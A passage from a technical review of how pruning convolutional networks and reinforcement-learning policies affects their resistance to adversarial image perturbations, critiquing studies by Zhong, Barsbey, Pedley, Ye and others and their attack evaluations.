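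Removing whole filters, the kind of pruning that speeds up a car's network, reduced clean accuracy more than removing single weights did. At 87.5% sparsity, clean accuracy fell to 79.6% with global filter pruning by weight size. Merkle and colleagues report that heavy pruning lowered resistance to PGD with every method. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, however, some filter-pruned networks beat the unpruned one even at high sparsity. The most resistant of the heavily pruned networks had been pruned at random, so a better choice of filters can't explain the gain.

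Jordao and Pedrini (2021) make the boldest claim for pruning as a defence in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*. They removed 10% of the filters from a normally trained ResNet-56 and fine-tuned it on clean CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 rose from 21.60% to 25.28%. It rose by only 0.64 points for a pruned MobileNetV2 and fell by 2.21 points for a pruned VGG-16.

FGSM was the only attack tested that used the network's gradients. The other tests blurred the pictures, changed their contrast or covered the centre with a black square. These help judge corruption robustness, but they don't involve an attacker who adapts to the network.

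Their own comparisons also suggest that pruning may not have caused the gain. When they trained the slimmer ResNet-56 from random weights for as long as the original, it gained 3.64 points under FGSM, almost exactly as much as the pruned and fine-tuned version. Doubling the training time reduced the gain to 1.64 points. The network's shape and the length of training therefore mattered at least as much as the inherited weights.

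In another experiment, they removed one filter at a time without fine-tuning. For about 80% of the filters, removal raised FGSM accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. Their count includes gains of any size, and almost any small disturbance probably makes a single-step attack slightly less effective. That explanation is more plausible than four fifths of the filters each making the network easier to fool.

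### Thirteen structured methods under the same attacks

*One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning* (Zhong, You and colleagues, 2023) made the broadest comparison of structured methods. The team tested 13 methods and variants on three ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. For each method, they started from the same unpruned networks, aimed for a similar pruned size and allowed about 300 epochs for fine-tuning or retraining. The attacks were FGSM and a PGD attack with three steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

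The table shows results for ResNet-56 at a pruning rate of about 44%. When a method produced several versions during fine-tuning, the table gives the one with the highest clean accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM, budget 0.1 | PGD, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 93.2% | 39.6% | 42.6% |
| SR-GKP | 94.1% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| CC | 94.0% | 29.3% | 37.9% |
| TMI-GKP | 94.0% | 42.2% | 43.5% |
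| LRF | 93.9% | 25.6% | 34.9% |
| FPGM | 93.6% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| NPPM | 93.6% | 29.1% | 37.1% |
| SFP | 93.2% | 43.8% | 44.1% |
| OTOv2, applied after training | 93.0% | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| L1Norm, variant B | 92.6% | 41.3% | 41.8% |
| L1Norm, variant A | 92.4% | 41.0% | 40.8% |
| DHP | 92.4% | 29.9% | 32.6% |
| OTOv2, from scratch | 91.6% | 23.6% | 25.5% |

LRF removes filters that a combination of others can replace, while FPGM removes filters close to the average of their layer. The two methods differ by a third of a point in clean accuracy, but by almost 18 points under FGSM and almost nine under PGD. On the deeper ResNet-110, pruning with CC slightly raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 38.2%. SFP, which sets filters to zero but lets them recover during training, reached 52.6% under PGD.

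Zhong and colleagues conclude that modern structured pruning methods are fragile under attack, often more so than older ones. The table supports this for CC, LRF and NPPM, all published in 2021. But SFP and FPGM, from 2018 and 2019, scored slightly higher for resistance than the unpruned network.

When fine-tuning stopped also affected the results. In one SR-GKP fine-tuning run at a pruning rate of 62.5%, one version of the network had 92.9% clean accuracy and 32.0% accuracy under PGD, while a version from another point in the run had 92.7% and 39.0%. Zhong and colleagues report the best version for each attack separately. This favours methods that prune at the start, which produce hundreds of usable versions, over SFP, which produces only one.

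On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, whether pruning helped or hurt depended on the starting network. Zhong and colleagues applied SR-GKP to two normally trained ResNet-50s and tested them against PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 6.66% to 8.08% for one network and fell from 9.27% to 7.85% for the other. These equal and opposite changes suggest that neither result is strong evidence about the pruning method.

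### Fine detail and smooth kernels

Zhong and colleagues looked for an explanation in the kind of image detail that networks use. Low frequencies in a picture carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Earlier research on unpruned networks had linked vulnerability to relying on high frequencies, because small changes to pixels can produce similar patterns. A smaller network might rely on high frequencies more if they make clean pictures easy to classify.

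To test this, Zhong and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images using only their high frequencies. A higher cutoff removes more of the broad shapes. The last row of the table repeats the PGD results for the same networks.

| Test pictures | Unpruned | CC | NPPM | L1Norm, variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.24% | 94.04% | 93.55% | 92.62% |
| High frequencies, cutoff 0.3 | 77.05% | 80.22% | 78.08% | 79.83% |
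| High frequencies, cutoff 0.5 | 50.77% | 57.49% | 55.47% | 56.06% |
| High frequencies, cutoff 0.7 | 22.79% | 25.78% | 21.92% | 27.15% |
| Complete, under 3-step PGD | 42.58% | 37.85% | 37.12% | 41.79% |

At the 0.5 cutoff, a person can hardly recognise the objects, yet the pruned networks beat the unpruned one by five to seven points. This supports the idea that pruning increases reliance on fine detail, but it does not explain the differences in resistance. The L1Norm network did better than the NPPM network on high frequencies at every cutoff, and it still kept almost five points more accuracy under PGD. The test left out SFP and FPGM, the filter-pruning methods with the best results under attack on this network.

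The remedy that Zhong and colleagues propose is to favour smooth kernels, in which neighbouring weights have similar values. A smooth kernel averages over nearby pixels and so responds less to fine detail. They score a kernel *k* as

$$\text{smoothness}(k) = \sum_{i} \; \sum_{j \text{ next to } i} \left| k_j^2 - k_i^2 \right|$$

where a low score means a smooth kernel. As written, the formula compares squares, so neighbouring weights of 1 and −1 count as perfectly smooth. A kernel that alternates between such weights would in fact respond strongly to fine detail.

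A filter contains many kernels, some smooth and some not, so removing whole filters gives little control over smoothness. SR-GKP removes grouped kernels instead. For example, a layer might have six input channels and six filters, with the filters divided into three groups of two. The two kernels that a group applies to one input channel form a grouped kernel. If SR-GKP removes three of the six grouped kernels in each group, each group uses three input channels, though different groups may use different ones. The layer then has half as many weights but still produces six output channels, and standard libraries can run it as a grouped convolution.

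The program first sorts the filters by smoothness and assigns them in turn to groups 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1, so that no group gets all the smooth ones. It then searches for a set of grouped kernels to keep, favoring kernels that are smooth and that differ from each other. For their reported results on the three ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Zhong and colleagues gave smoothness between 10 and 50% of the weight in this choice, depending on the network.

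The procedure needs no adversarial images and can reduce actual running time. In one test, removing half the kernels of a layer cut its running time from 129.6 to 73.0 milliseconds, although Zhong and colleagues found that layers of some shapes became slower.

There is little evidence that smoothness itself increases resistance. Like SR-GKP, TMI-GKP removes grouped kernels, but it doesn't use smoothness to choose them. In the versions with the best clean accuracy, SR-GKP's accuracy under PGD was 3.9 points higher than TMI-GKP's on ResNet-32, 0.4 higher on ResNet-56 and 0.1 lower on ResNet-110. When Zhong and colleagues removed the least smooth grouped kernels, using no other criterion, accuracy on ResNet-56 under FGSM at a budget of 0.1 fell from 41.2% to 25.0%. Adding a 10% weight for smoothness to SFP lowered its accuracy under PGD from 44.1% to 41.4%.

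### How a weak attack makes a network look resistant

Zhong and colleagues report surprisingly high accuracy under PGD for networks trained without adversarial images. The unpruned ResNet-56 kept 42.6% accuracy and an unpruned VGG-16 kept 65.0%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 50.0% under seven steps with the same perturbation budget, while Wang and colleagues' normally trained one kept 0.5%. The networks differ, but ordinary training is very unlikely to have made a VGG-16 more robust than adversarial training made Mądry's network. Zhong and colleagues' three-step attack probably missed perturbed images that their networks would misclassify.

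One reason is that three steps of 2/255 move a pixel value by at most 6/255, so an attack that starts from the original picture can't use its whole budget of 8/255. It also has few chances to correct its direction. FGSM has none, because it calculates the gradient once and then takes the largest step allowed. If the loss surface is curved, that direction may stop being useful partway, and a larger budget can carry the picture past the region that the network misclassifies.

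The second reason is the weakness that Croce and Hein found in PGD, which can stall when a network is very confident. Fine-tuning may increase that confidence. If a pruned network's raw outputs double during fine-tuning while its decisions stay the same, it still makes the same errors on the same altered pictures, but PGD may stall before finding them, and robust accuracy would then appear to rise. A method that leaves a network less confident could seem to reduce resistance for the same reason. Some of the gaps between the 13 methods may therefore reflect differences in confidence rather than resistance.

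A comparison on VGG-16 makes this more plausible. Zhong and colleagues set SR-GKP against the channel-pruning version of HARP, a robust pruning method.

| Method | Last stage of training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-GKP | 300 epochs on clean pictures | 93.95% | 66.62% |
| HARP | 300 epochs on clean pictures | 91.66% | 3.30% |
| HARP | 100 epochs of adversarial training | 72.06% | 50.93% |

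SR-GKP's two accuracies are each the best from the whole run, so they may come from different versions of the network. Zhong and colleagues credit SR-GKP with beating a method that uses adversarial training, and suspect that HARP does poorly because it was not designed mainly for structured pruning. That would not explain why two networks of the same type, both fine-tuned for 300 epochs on clean images, differ by 63 points. More likely, PGD worked on HARP's network and got stuck on the other. A longer attack, using a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs, could test this.

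Training against a weak attack can mislead in a similar way. Wang and colleagues trained their digit network on FGSM pictures, and it then reached 84.7% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.3 but only 0.5% under PGD. Removing filters containing 70% of its parameters lowered the FGSM accuracy to 60.1% and raised the PGD accuracy to 1.7%. Pruning therefore appeared to do serious damage when tested with FGSM, although it more than tripled the network's near-zero accuracy under PGD.

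An attack can also be weak because the tester generated it on a different network from the one being tested. Jordao and Pedrini generated FGSM images on pruned and unpruned versions of ResNet-56, then tested each version on the other's images. Accuracy was 33 to 34%. On images generated from the pruned network itself, that network's accuracy was 25.3%. A tester who reuses attacks from before pruning will therefore overestimate the pruned network's resistance to a white-box attacker.

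Merkle and colleagues took more care, using 40 PGD steps from random starting points and generating attacks separately for each pruned network. But they used only gradient-based attacks because they assumed that pruning does not hide gradients. This is risky, since overconfidence can weaken an ordinary network's gradients. None of the five studies used AutoAttack, whose black-box component would have helped detect this problem, though Piras and colleagues have since used AutoAttack to re-evaluate robust pruning.

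The disagreement over normally trained networks is therefore mostly about small budgets and weak attacks. Light pruning may help a little in those cases and heavy pruning usually hurts, but neither usefully protects a traffic-light network against a strong attacker.

### Pruning a network that resists attack

Pruning could reduce the resistance a network gains from adversarial training. Wang and colleagues trained their digit network against 40-step PGD and continued adversarial training while they pruned it. They chose what to remove by weight size alone, as ordinary pruning does.

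| What they removed | Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 99.0% | 92.5% |
| Single weights | 85% | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| Single weights | 94% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| Filters | 40% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Filters | 65% | 98.9% | 75.4% |

Removing 65% of the digit network's parameters as whole filters lowered its accuracy under PGD by 17 points but barely changed its accuracy on clean images. Removing far more parameters as individual weights lowered accuracy under PGD by less than two points. On CIFAR-10, however, the larger WideResNet kept all its resistance after losing half its parameters as filters. It probably had more capacity to spare than the digit network, which has only three convolutional layers.

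These experiments show that an ordinary score can be good enough if adversarial training continues after pruning. They don't show what happens when an engineer prunes a robust network and fine-tunes it on clean images. HARP's results on VGG-16 suggest that this could leave the network with little resistance. Both HARP networks in the table started from the same kind of normally trained network and went through 20 epochs of adversarial training during pruning. Accuracy under PGD was 50.93% after adversarial fine-tuning and 3.30% after clean fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues don't report how robust the networks were just before fine-tuning, so part of the gap may be resistance that adversarial fine-tuning added rather than resistance that clean fine-tuning destroyed.

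*Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that most existing ways of making networks compact did not preserve their resistance to attack.

Sparsity can also help an adversarially trained network. Such networks tend to overfit, resisting attacks on their training pictures much better than attacks on new ones. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that adding a suitable amount of sparsity during adversarial training narrows this gap considerably while keeping accuracy competitive on both clean and attacked pictures. The claim that pruning improves robustness is more useful here than for a normally trained network, because the adversarially trained network resists attacks on new pictures. The paper leaves the removal of channels and blocks to future work, so it does not show that a network made faster in this way would benefit too.

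## Why pruning could weaken or strengthen a network against attack

The high-frequency test did not explain why some pruned networks resist attack better than others. Another possible explanation is their weights, which determine how much a small change to a picture can grow as it passes through the network. Two papers from 2025 build on this idea and seem to reach opposite conclusions.

### How far a layer can amplify a change

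A Lipschitz constant limits amplification. If a network *g* has the Lipschitz constant *K*, then for any two pictures *x* and *z*

$$\|g(x) - g(z)\| \le K\,\|x - z\|$$

With *K* = 3, changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.03. The size of a change can be either the largest change to any single value (‖·‖<sub>∞</sub>), which matches the usual perturbation budget, or the ordinary length of the vector of changes (‖·‖₂).

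For one layer that multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of *W*. Under ‖·‖<sub>∞</sub>, this is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. An attacker reaches it by changing every input by the full budget, increasing it where that row's weight is positive and decreasing it where the weight is negative. Under ‖·‖₂, the operator norm is the largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which *W* stretches any vector.

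The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases the difference between two inputs. Multiplying the norms of all layers therefore gives a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network. This constant is usually much too high, because the directions that the layers stretch most usually don't line up.

A Lipschitz constant can be used to prove that a classifier resists attack. Suppose each raw output changes by at most *K* times the change in the input, and the correct class leads by a margin *m*. An attack with budget ε can lower the correct class's output by at most *K*ε and raise another class's output by at most *K*ε, so it must fail if *m* > 2*K*ε. A proof that covers every attack within the budget is called a certificate. A network may also resist attacks when no certificate exists.

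### Three layers with the same total weight

The Frobenius norm measures the total weight in a layer as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It is 2 for each of these 4 × 4 layers.

| Layer | Largest row sum | Largest singular value | Largest output change at 8/255 per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (ones on the diagonal) | 1 | 1 | 0.031 |
| A single weight of 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.063 |
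| One row of four ones | 4 | 2 | 0.125 |

An engineer could delete three rows from either of the last two layers without changing what the layer computes, because those rows hold only zeros. Deleting any row of the identity matrix, however, loses an input. In this example, the layers that are easiest to prune also amplify an attack the most.

Amplifying an attack does harm only if the layer amplifies the picture's signal less. For the input (0.5, 0, 0, 0), the identity and the row of ones both give 0.5 as their largest output. Adding 8/255 to every input raises that output by 6% with the identity and by 25% with the row of ones. For the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the row of ones gives 2, and the increase is 6% with either matrix. A high norm is therefore dangerous when the attack aligns with the layer's sensitive direction better than the picture does.

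### The argument from compressibility

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that the property that makes a network easy to prune also makes it easier to fool.

They begin with a definition of compressibility. Take a list of numbers θ and set all but the *k* largest to zero, which gives θ<sub>k</sub>. The list is (*q*, *k*, ε)-compressible if

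$$\frac{\|\theta - \theta_k\|_q}{\|\theta\|_q} \le \epsilon$$

Here ε is the share lost by the compression, not the attacker's budget. For filter pruning, the list holds the row sums of a layer, with each filter written out as one row. Row sums of 10, 2, 1 and 1 total 14, so keeping the two largest rows loses 2/14, or 14%. For low-rank compression, which replaces a matrix with a product of thinner ones, the list holds the singular values.

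The next premise is that concentration raises the norm when the total weight is fixed. For a layer with *h* rows and *h* columns, Barsbey and colleagues prove that

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h k_r} + h\epsilon_r}{k}\,\|W\|_F$$

The spread β is the gap between the largest row sum and the *k*-th, divided by the largest. The terms *k*<sub>r</sub> and ε<sub>r</sub> describe compressibility within each row. The bound rises when fewer rows dominate or when the dominant rows are unequal. For the three small layers, the bound is 1, 4 and 8, which ranks them correctly, but the last two values are twice the true norms.

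A higher upper bound doesn't prove that the norm itself is higher. The lower bounds in the paper's appendix are better support. For singular values,

$$\|W\|_2 \ge \sqrt{\frac{1-h\epsilon^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F$$

If one of a layer's singular values is large and the rest are close to zero, the large one is about equal to the layer's Frobenius norm. If four are equal and the rest are zero, each is half the Frobenius norm. This comparison requires the Frobenius norm to stay fixed, because halving every weight halves every singular value without changing how compressible the layer is.

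The argument also requires attackers to find the sensitive directions. A layer turns a change *a* into

$$Wa = \sigma_1 (v_1^{\top}a)\,u_1 + \sigma_2 (v_2^{\top}a)\,u_2 + \dots$$

where the σ are the singular values and the *u* and *v* are the matching output and input directions. A change along *v*₁ therefore grows by the factor σ₁. Barsbey and colleagues trained two networks with one hidden layer of 400 units on CIFAR-10, one of them with a penalty that concentrates the singular values. Across 100 pictures, attacks on the ordinary network used all of its 20 strongest directions, while attacks on the compressible one used only a few. The attack also grew relative to the picture's own signal, so this was not a case where both grew equally. In one example, white-box PGD settled on the strongest direction within six steps. A black-box attack that estimates the gradient from queries took about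 200.

Amplification builds up over several layers only if the layers are aligned. If one layer enlarges a change in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer's output, the change disappears. Barsbey and colleagues account for this by including an alignment factor of at most 1 between layers in their bound. In a small digit classifier, the layers' norms rose with compressibility, but alignment followed no consistent pattern. The complete bound rose with the measured increase in loss under attack but was about ten times as large, which makes it useful for comparing networks but far too loose to certify one.

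### What happens when a network becomes easier to prune

Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained image transformers with a penalty that pushes whole rows of weights towards zero, but did not remove any rows. ViT classified CIFAR-10 pictures, and Swin classified photographs of house numbers. For networks trained without attacked pictures, they used an attack budget of 2/255.

| Penalty | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
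|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Swin lost 30 points of accuracy under attack but only 1.4 on clean pictures. Light penalties lowered accuracy by two or three points, so the damage comes mainly from strong concentration. But these networks had little resistance to lose. In a separate test at 8/255, a ViT trained without attacked pictures classified none correctly, and one trained with attacked pictures as half of each batch classified 17.9% correctly.

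The evidence on adversarially trained networks matters more for a car. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks at 8/255. Robustness rose overall, but the compressible networks were still less robust than the ordinary ones by a similar relative amount. They also fine-tuned one ordinary and one strongly compressible network, both normally trained, for ten epochs with varying shares of adversarial images. A larger share lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy in both networks, but the compressible one remained less robust throughout. The paper shows these results in charts without printed accuracies, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. For normally trained ResNet-18s, AutoAttack produced the same pattern, so weak attacks do not explain the gap there.

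Barsbey and colleagues removed growing numbers of filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, one compressible and one ordinary. The compressible network never reached the accuracy or resistance to attack that the ordinary one had before pruning, but it lost considerably less of both as filters were removed. If a car's computer has room only for a heavily pruned network, the compressible one may be the better choice even though it was worse at full size.

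Fine-tuning reduced robustness further. Barsbey and colleagues pruned an adversarially trained ResNet-18, fine-tuned it on clean images, and found that robustness fell much faster than clean accuracy as sparsity increased. They report the same pattern after adversarial fine-tuning, which is more surprising because HARP's pruned VGG-16 did far better with adversarial fine-tuning than with clean fine-tuning.

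Other tests support the view that concentration is the cause, rather than large weights in general. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on many pictures, so an attacker doesn't have to compute a new one for every frame. Raising a network's compressibility made it weaker against both ordinary and universal attacks, while raising its total weight made it weaker only against ordinary ones.

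Sparsity within a row has the opposite effect from concentration across rows, as the single weight of 2 and the row of four ones illustrate. In the experiments, a penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from concentrated rows. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues' digit network kept nearly all its resistance when it lost individual weights but not when it lost filters.

Barsbey and colleagues derive two remedies from their bound. The first replaces a fixed pruning rate per layer with a fixed limit, ε, on the share of weight each layer can lose. At a limit of 15%, a layer with row sums of 10, 2, 1 and 1 can lose two rows, while a layer with four equal rows can lose none. The second reduces the spread in filter size during training by penalising differences among the largest 5% of filters in each layer. Row sums of 6, 6, 1 and 1 are just as compressible as 10, 2, 1 and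 1, but their largest row sum is 6 instead of 10. On a mildly compressible network, these changes preserved much more accuracy and resistance to attack under pruning. This improvement only partly supports the theory, because the first remedy also avoids removing too much of a sensitive layer, which would help any pruned network.

### A theorem in favour of pruning

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, study reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The attacker alters what the policy observes, within a budget ε, while the simulated world continues from its true state. Let *V*(*s*) be the expected future reward from state *s*, with later rewards discounted, and Ṽ(*s*) the same quantity under the worst attack. The theorem limits the loss:

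$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha\, c\, \tilde L\, \epsilon$$

The constant α depends on the size and discounting of rewards, and *c* depends on how the policy turns outputs into actions. L̃ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For each layer, Pedley and colleagues take the smaller of the Frobenius norm and the square root of the product of the largest row sum and the largest column sum. They multiply these numbers by the Lipschitz constants of the activations to get L̃. Setting a weight to zero cannot raise any of these norms, so pruning cannot raise the bound.

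The proof covers feedforward networks that output either the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance or the probabilities of discrete actions. It assumes that rewards are bounded and that pruning removes weights without changing the rest of the network. Once training resumes, the weights can grow, and Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that robustness may then fall.

Setting a single weight to zero can raise a layer's operator norm (its largest singular value) even though it lowers the Frobenius norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has an operator norm of 1.41, which rises to 1.62 when the −1 is set to zero. Removing a whole row or column never raises the operator norm, so for structured pruning the single-layer guarantee holds for the exact operator norm too.

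Pedley and colleagues trained policies with two hidden layers of 256 units to control three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a running "half-cheetah" and a two-legged walker. They removed individual weights during training, ran each setting five times, and attacked the observations in four ways. The table shows two of the four pruning methods. Returns, or total rewards, are scaled so that an unpruned policy trained to resist altered observations scores 1.

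| Task | Pruning | Best sparsity | Clean return | Average return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper | Smallest weights | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| hopper | Random | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| halfcheetah | Smallest weights | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| halfcheetah | Random | 85% | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| walker2d | Smallest weights | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| walker2d | Random | 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 |

Returns under attack rose by 23 to 37%, but several details weaken the result. The paper selects the best sparsity by the highest combined score in the same runs that supply its table, which tends to inflate the gains. Its text puts the best range for halfcheetah at 50 to 70% and describes a collapse beyond 50% for walker2d, but its table lists best sparsities of 90% and 70% for these robots when the smallest weights are removed. Pedley and colleagues recommend removing the smallest weights, although random pruning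 gave the higher average return under attack on all three robots.

Individual runs varied a great deal. Pedley and colleagues report the worst run for each robot and method, averaged over the attacks, and in seven of twelve cases it fell below the unpruned baseline. For walker2d with the smallest weights removed, it reached only 53% of the baseline. These results poorly support their statement that the gains persist across training runs.

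### Whether the two results conflict

In the theorems, Pedley and colleagues compare a network with the same network after some weights have become zero, which lowers its total weight, while Barsbey and colleagues compare layers that have equal total weight but distribute it differently.

Removing two of the identity layer's four rows lowers the Frobenius norm from 2 to 1.41 and leaves the largest row sum at 1, which is consistent with Pedley and colleagues' theorem. If fine-tuning then enlarges the two remaining weights until the Frobenius norm is back at 2, each weight and the largest row sum become 1.41, so the layer amplifies an attack 41% more than before pruning.

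One of Barsbey and colleagues' experiments shows both effects. Their standard penalty on rows both shrinks and concentrates weights. At very low strength, it slightly increased the resistance of a ResNet-18. As the penalty grew, the effect of concentration outweighed that of shrinking, and resistance fell.

Batch normalisation can also undo part of the reduction without any change to the weights. If an output channel sums four uncorrelated input channels of equal variance and pruning removes two, the standard deviation of the sum falls by a factor of 1.41. Once fine-tuning updates the batch-normalisation statistics, the layer divides by this smaller standard deviation, which increases the effect of each remaining weight by 41%. Neither theorem models batch normalisation, though most networks that process camera images use it.

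Even with frozen weights and no batch normalisation, pruning can make a network more sensitive. Suppose two hidden units both pass on an input *x*, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, so no attack can change it. Removing one unit leaves *x* or −*x* as the output, so an attack that changes *x* now changes the output by the same amount. Pedley and colleagues' bound on the Lipschitz constant falls from 2 to 1, while the true constant rises from 0 to 1. They concede that pruning does not necessarily shrink a sharper, local version of their bound.

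Their certificate is also too loose to be informative for the robots they tested. With their discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward per step. Their policies' standard deviation of 0.1 makes *c* about 4, and the hopper's budget is 0.075. Discounted total rewards cannot differ by more than 200 times the largest reward per step, so the bound is informative only if L̃ is below about 0.034. A policy with a constant that small would barely react to its observations. Removing every weight would make the robot fall over, but it would also lower the bound to zero, because changing the observations cannot affect a policy that ignores them.

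Pruning may make an image classifier easier to certify without making it more robust. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2023) reports that pruning generally improves certified robustness against attacks that change each pixel by no more than a set amount. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, prune networks because excess parameters hamper certification against changes such as brightness and contrast. Suppose an unpruned network withstands every permitted attack on 60% of pictures, but a verifier can prove this for only 30%. Pruning might raise the proven share to 40% while lowering the true share to 50%. A carmaker that needs a proof might accept that trade, but one that only wants fewer misread traffic lights would be worse off.

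The title "Pruning cannot hurt robustness" therefore overstates the theorem. Barsbey and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to a network that an engineer prunes by filters and then fine-tunes, although they have not shown how much resistance it must lose. They also found lower norms in networks pruned with HARP and with grouped kernel pruning, the approach behind SR-GKP, than in simpler pruned networks. The HARP comparison is hard to interpret because HARP uses adversarial training and its baseline did not. Grouped kernel pruning doesn't use adversarial training, so the pruning method itself probably lowered the norms in that case, but its reported resistance was measured only against a three-step attack.

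## How robustness is made part of the pruning problem

A robust pruning method can use adversarial images to set the weights, choose which channels to remove, and decide how many channels each layer can lose. The methods differ mainly in which of these decisions they make together. Their results suggest that some of the decisions matter more than others.

### The joint problem

Adding the attacker from adversarial training to the pruning problem gives

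$$\min_{\theta,\; m \in \{0,1\}^p,\; \|m\|_0 \le k} \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The method looks for weights θ and a mask *m* that keeps at most *k* parameters, such that the loss is small on the worst permitted version of every image. For channel pruning, the limit can apply to operations instead of parameters.

Gradient descent can't choose the mask because each entry must be either zero or one. Trying masks one at a time is impractical even in ordinary pruning, and robustness makes it harder because evaluating each mask fairly requires a full run of adversarial training. Weights that suit a layer of 64 filters may not suit the 48 that remain after pruning. The attacks also depend on the mask. Attacks prepared on a different network are weaker, so a method that reuses old attacks after changing the mask would underestimate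 the worst-case loss.

### Clean and robust importance

A channel's clean importance is the rise in the ordinary loss when the channel is removed. Its robust importance is the corresponding rise in the loss under attack, and the two can have opposite signs.

Suppose a classifier recognises a red light when the weighted sum of two channels is above zero. Channel A carries the bright disc of the lamp, with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 1. Channel B carries faint texture, with a value of 0.02 and a weight of 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the attacker can change each channel's value directly by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

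| Channels kept | Sum on the clean picture | Sum under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.355 |
| A only | 0.50 | 0.469 |
| B only | 0.20 | −0.114 |

Both channels help on clean pictures, but under attack B does more harm than good, because the attacker can change its value by more than the signal it carries. Pruning by weight size would keep B and remove A, which is the worst choice because the attacker could then hide the red light.

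Adversarial training would also reduce B's weight, since B increases the loss on attacked pictures. Weight size should then be a better guide to robust importance. This may be why Wang and colleagues' WideResNet kept its resistance when they removed half its parameters by filter size alone. A method therefore gains less from scoring channels under attack if adversarial training has already matched weight size closely to robust importance.

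### Two copies of the weights

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, avoid the missing gradient by keeping two copies of each layer's weights. One copy, θ, trains on attacked pictures and may use every filter. The other, *z*, must respect the size limit. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general technique for splitting one hard problem into two easier ones, gradually brings the copies together. For each layer *l*, it repeats three steps:

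$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta} \; \Big[\text{loss under attack} + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_l \|\theta_l - z_l + u_l\|_2^2\Big]$$

$$z_l \leftarrow \Pi_{S_l}(\theta_l + u_l), \qquad u_l \leftarrow u_l + \theta_l - z_l$$

The training step is ordinary adversarial training with PGD, plus a penalty that pulls θ towards the copy that fits. The projection Π then finds the nearest weights that respect the limit. For filter pruning, this takes no search at all: it adds up the squared values in each filter, keeps the allowed number of filters with the largest totals, and sets the others to zero. The last step adds the remaining gap between the copies to a running total *u*. (Ye and colleagues print that step with an extra factor ρ, which belongs to a different way of scaling *u*.)

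The running total lets the method reverse an early choice. Suppose a layer can keep only one of two filters, each a single weight, with values of 0.9 and 0.5. The projection keeps the first and sets the second to zero, which leaves a gap of 0.5 that is added to the running total. In the next round, the penalty pulls the second weight towards −0.5 rather than zero. If the weight falls to 0.3, the projection compares 0.9 with 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and again keeps the first filter. But if the loss on attacked pictures holds the weight at 0.45, the sum is 0.95 and the projection keeps the second filter.

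Because a network's loss is not convex, ADMM finds a good local solution at best. Ye and colleagues removed the same share of filters from every layer. The table shows their results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under PGD second. The comparison method removes the filters from an adversarially trained network in a single step and then retrains the network.

| Filters kept in each layer | ADMM | Removal, then retraining |
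|---|---|---|
| All | 82.7% / 49.3% | – |
| 1/2 | 81.8% / 48.0% | 80.8% / 46.4% |
| 1/4 | 78.9% / 47.2% | 78.6% / 46.2% |
| 1/8 | 71.8% / 42.9% | 69.5% / 42.1% |
| 1/16 | 64.2% / 38.0% | 60.3% / 36.2% |

Keeping half the filters cuts operations to about a quarter and lowers accuracy under attack by 1.3 points. ADMM accounts for only part of this result, because the simpler method is never more than two points less accurate under attack. Without retraining, almost all the networks pruned in one go fell to 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes, so most of the recovery came from adversarial training after pruning.

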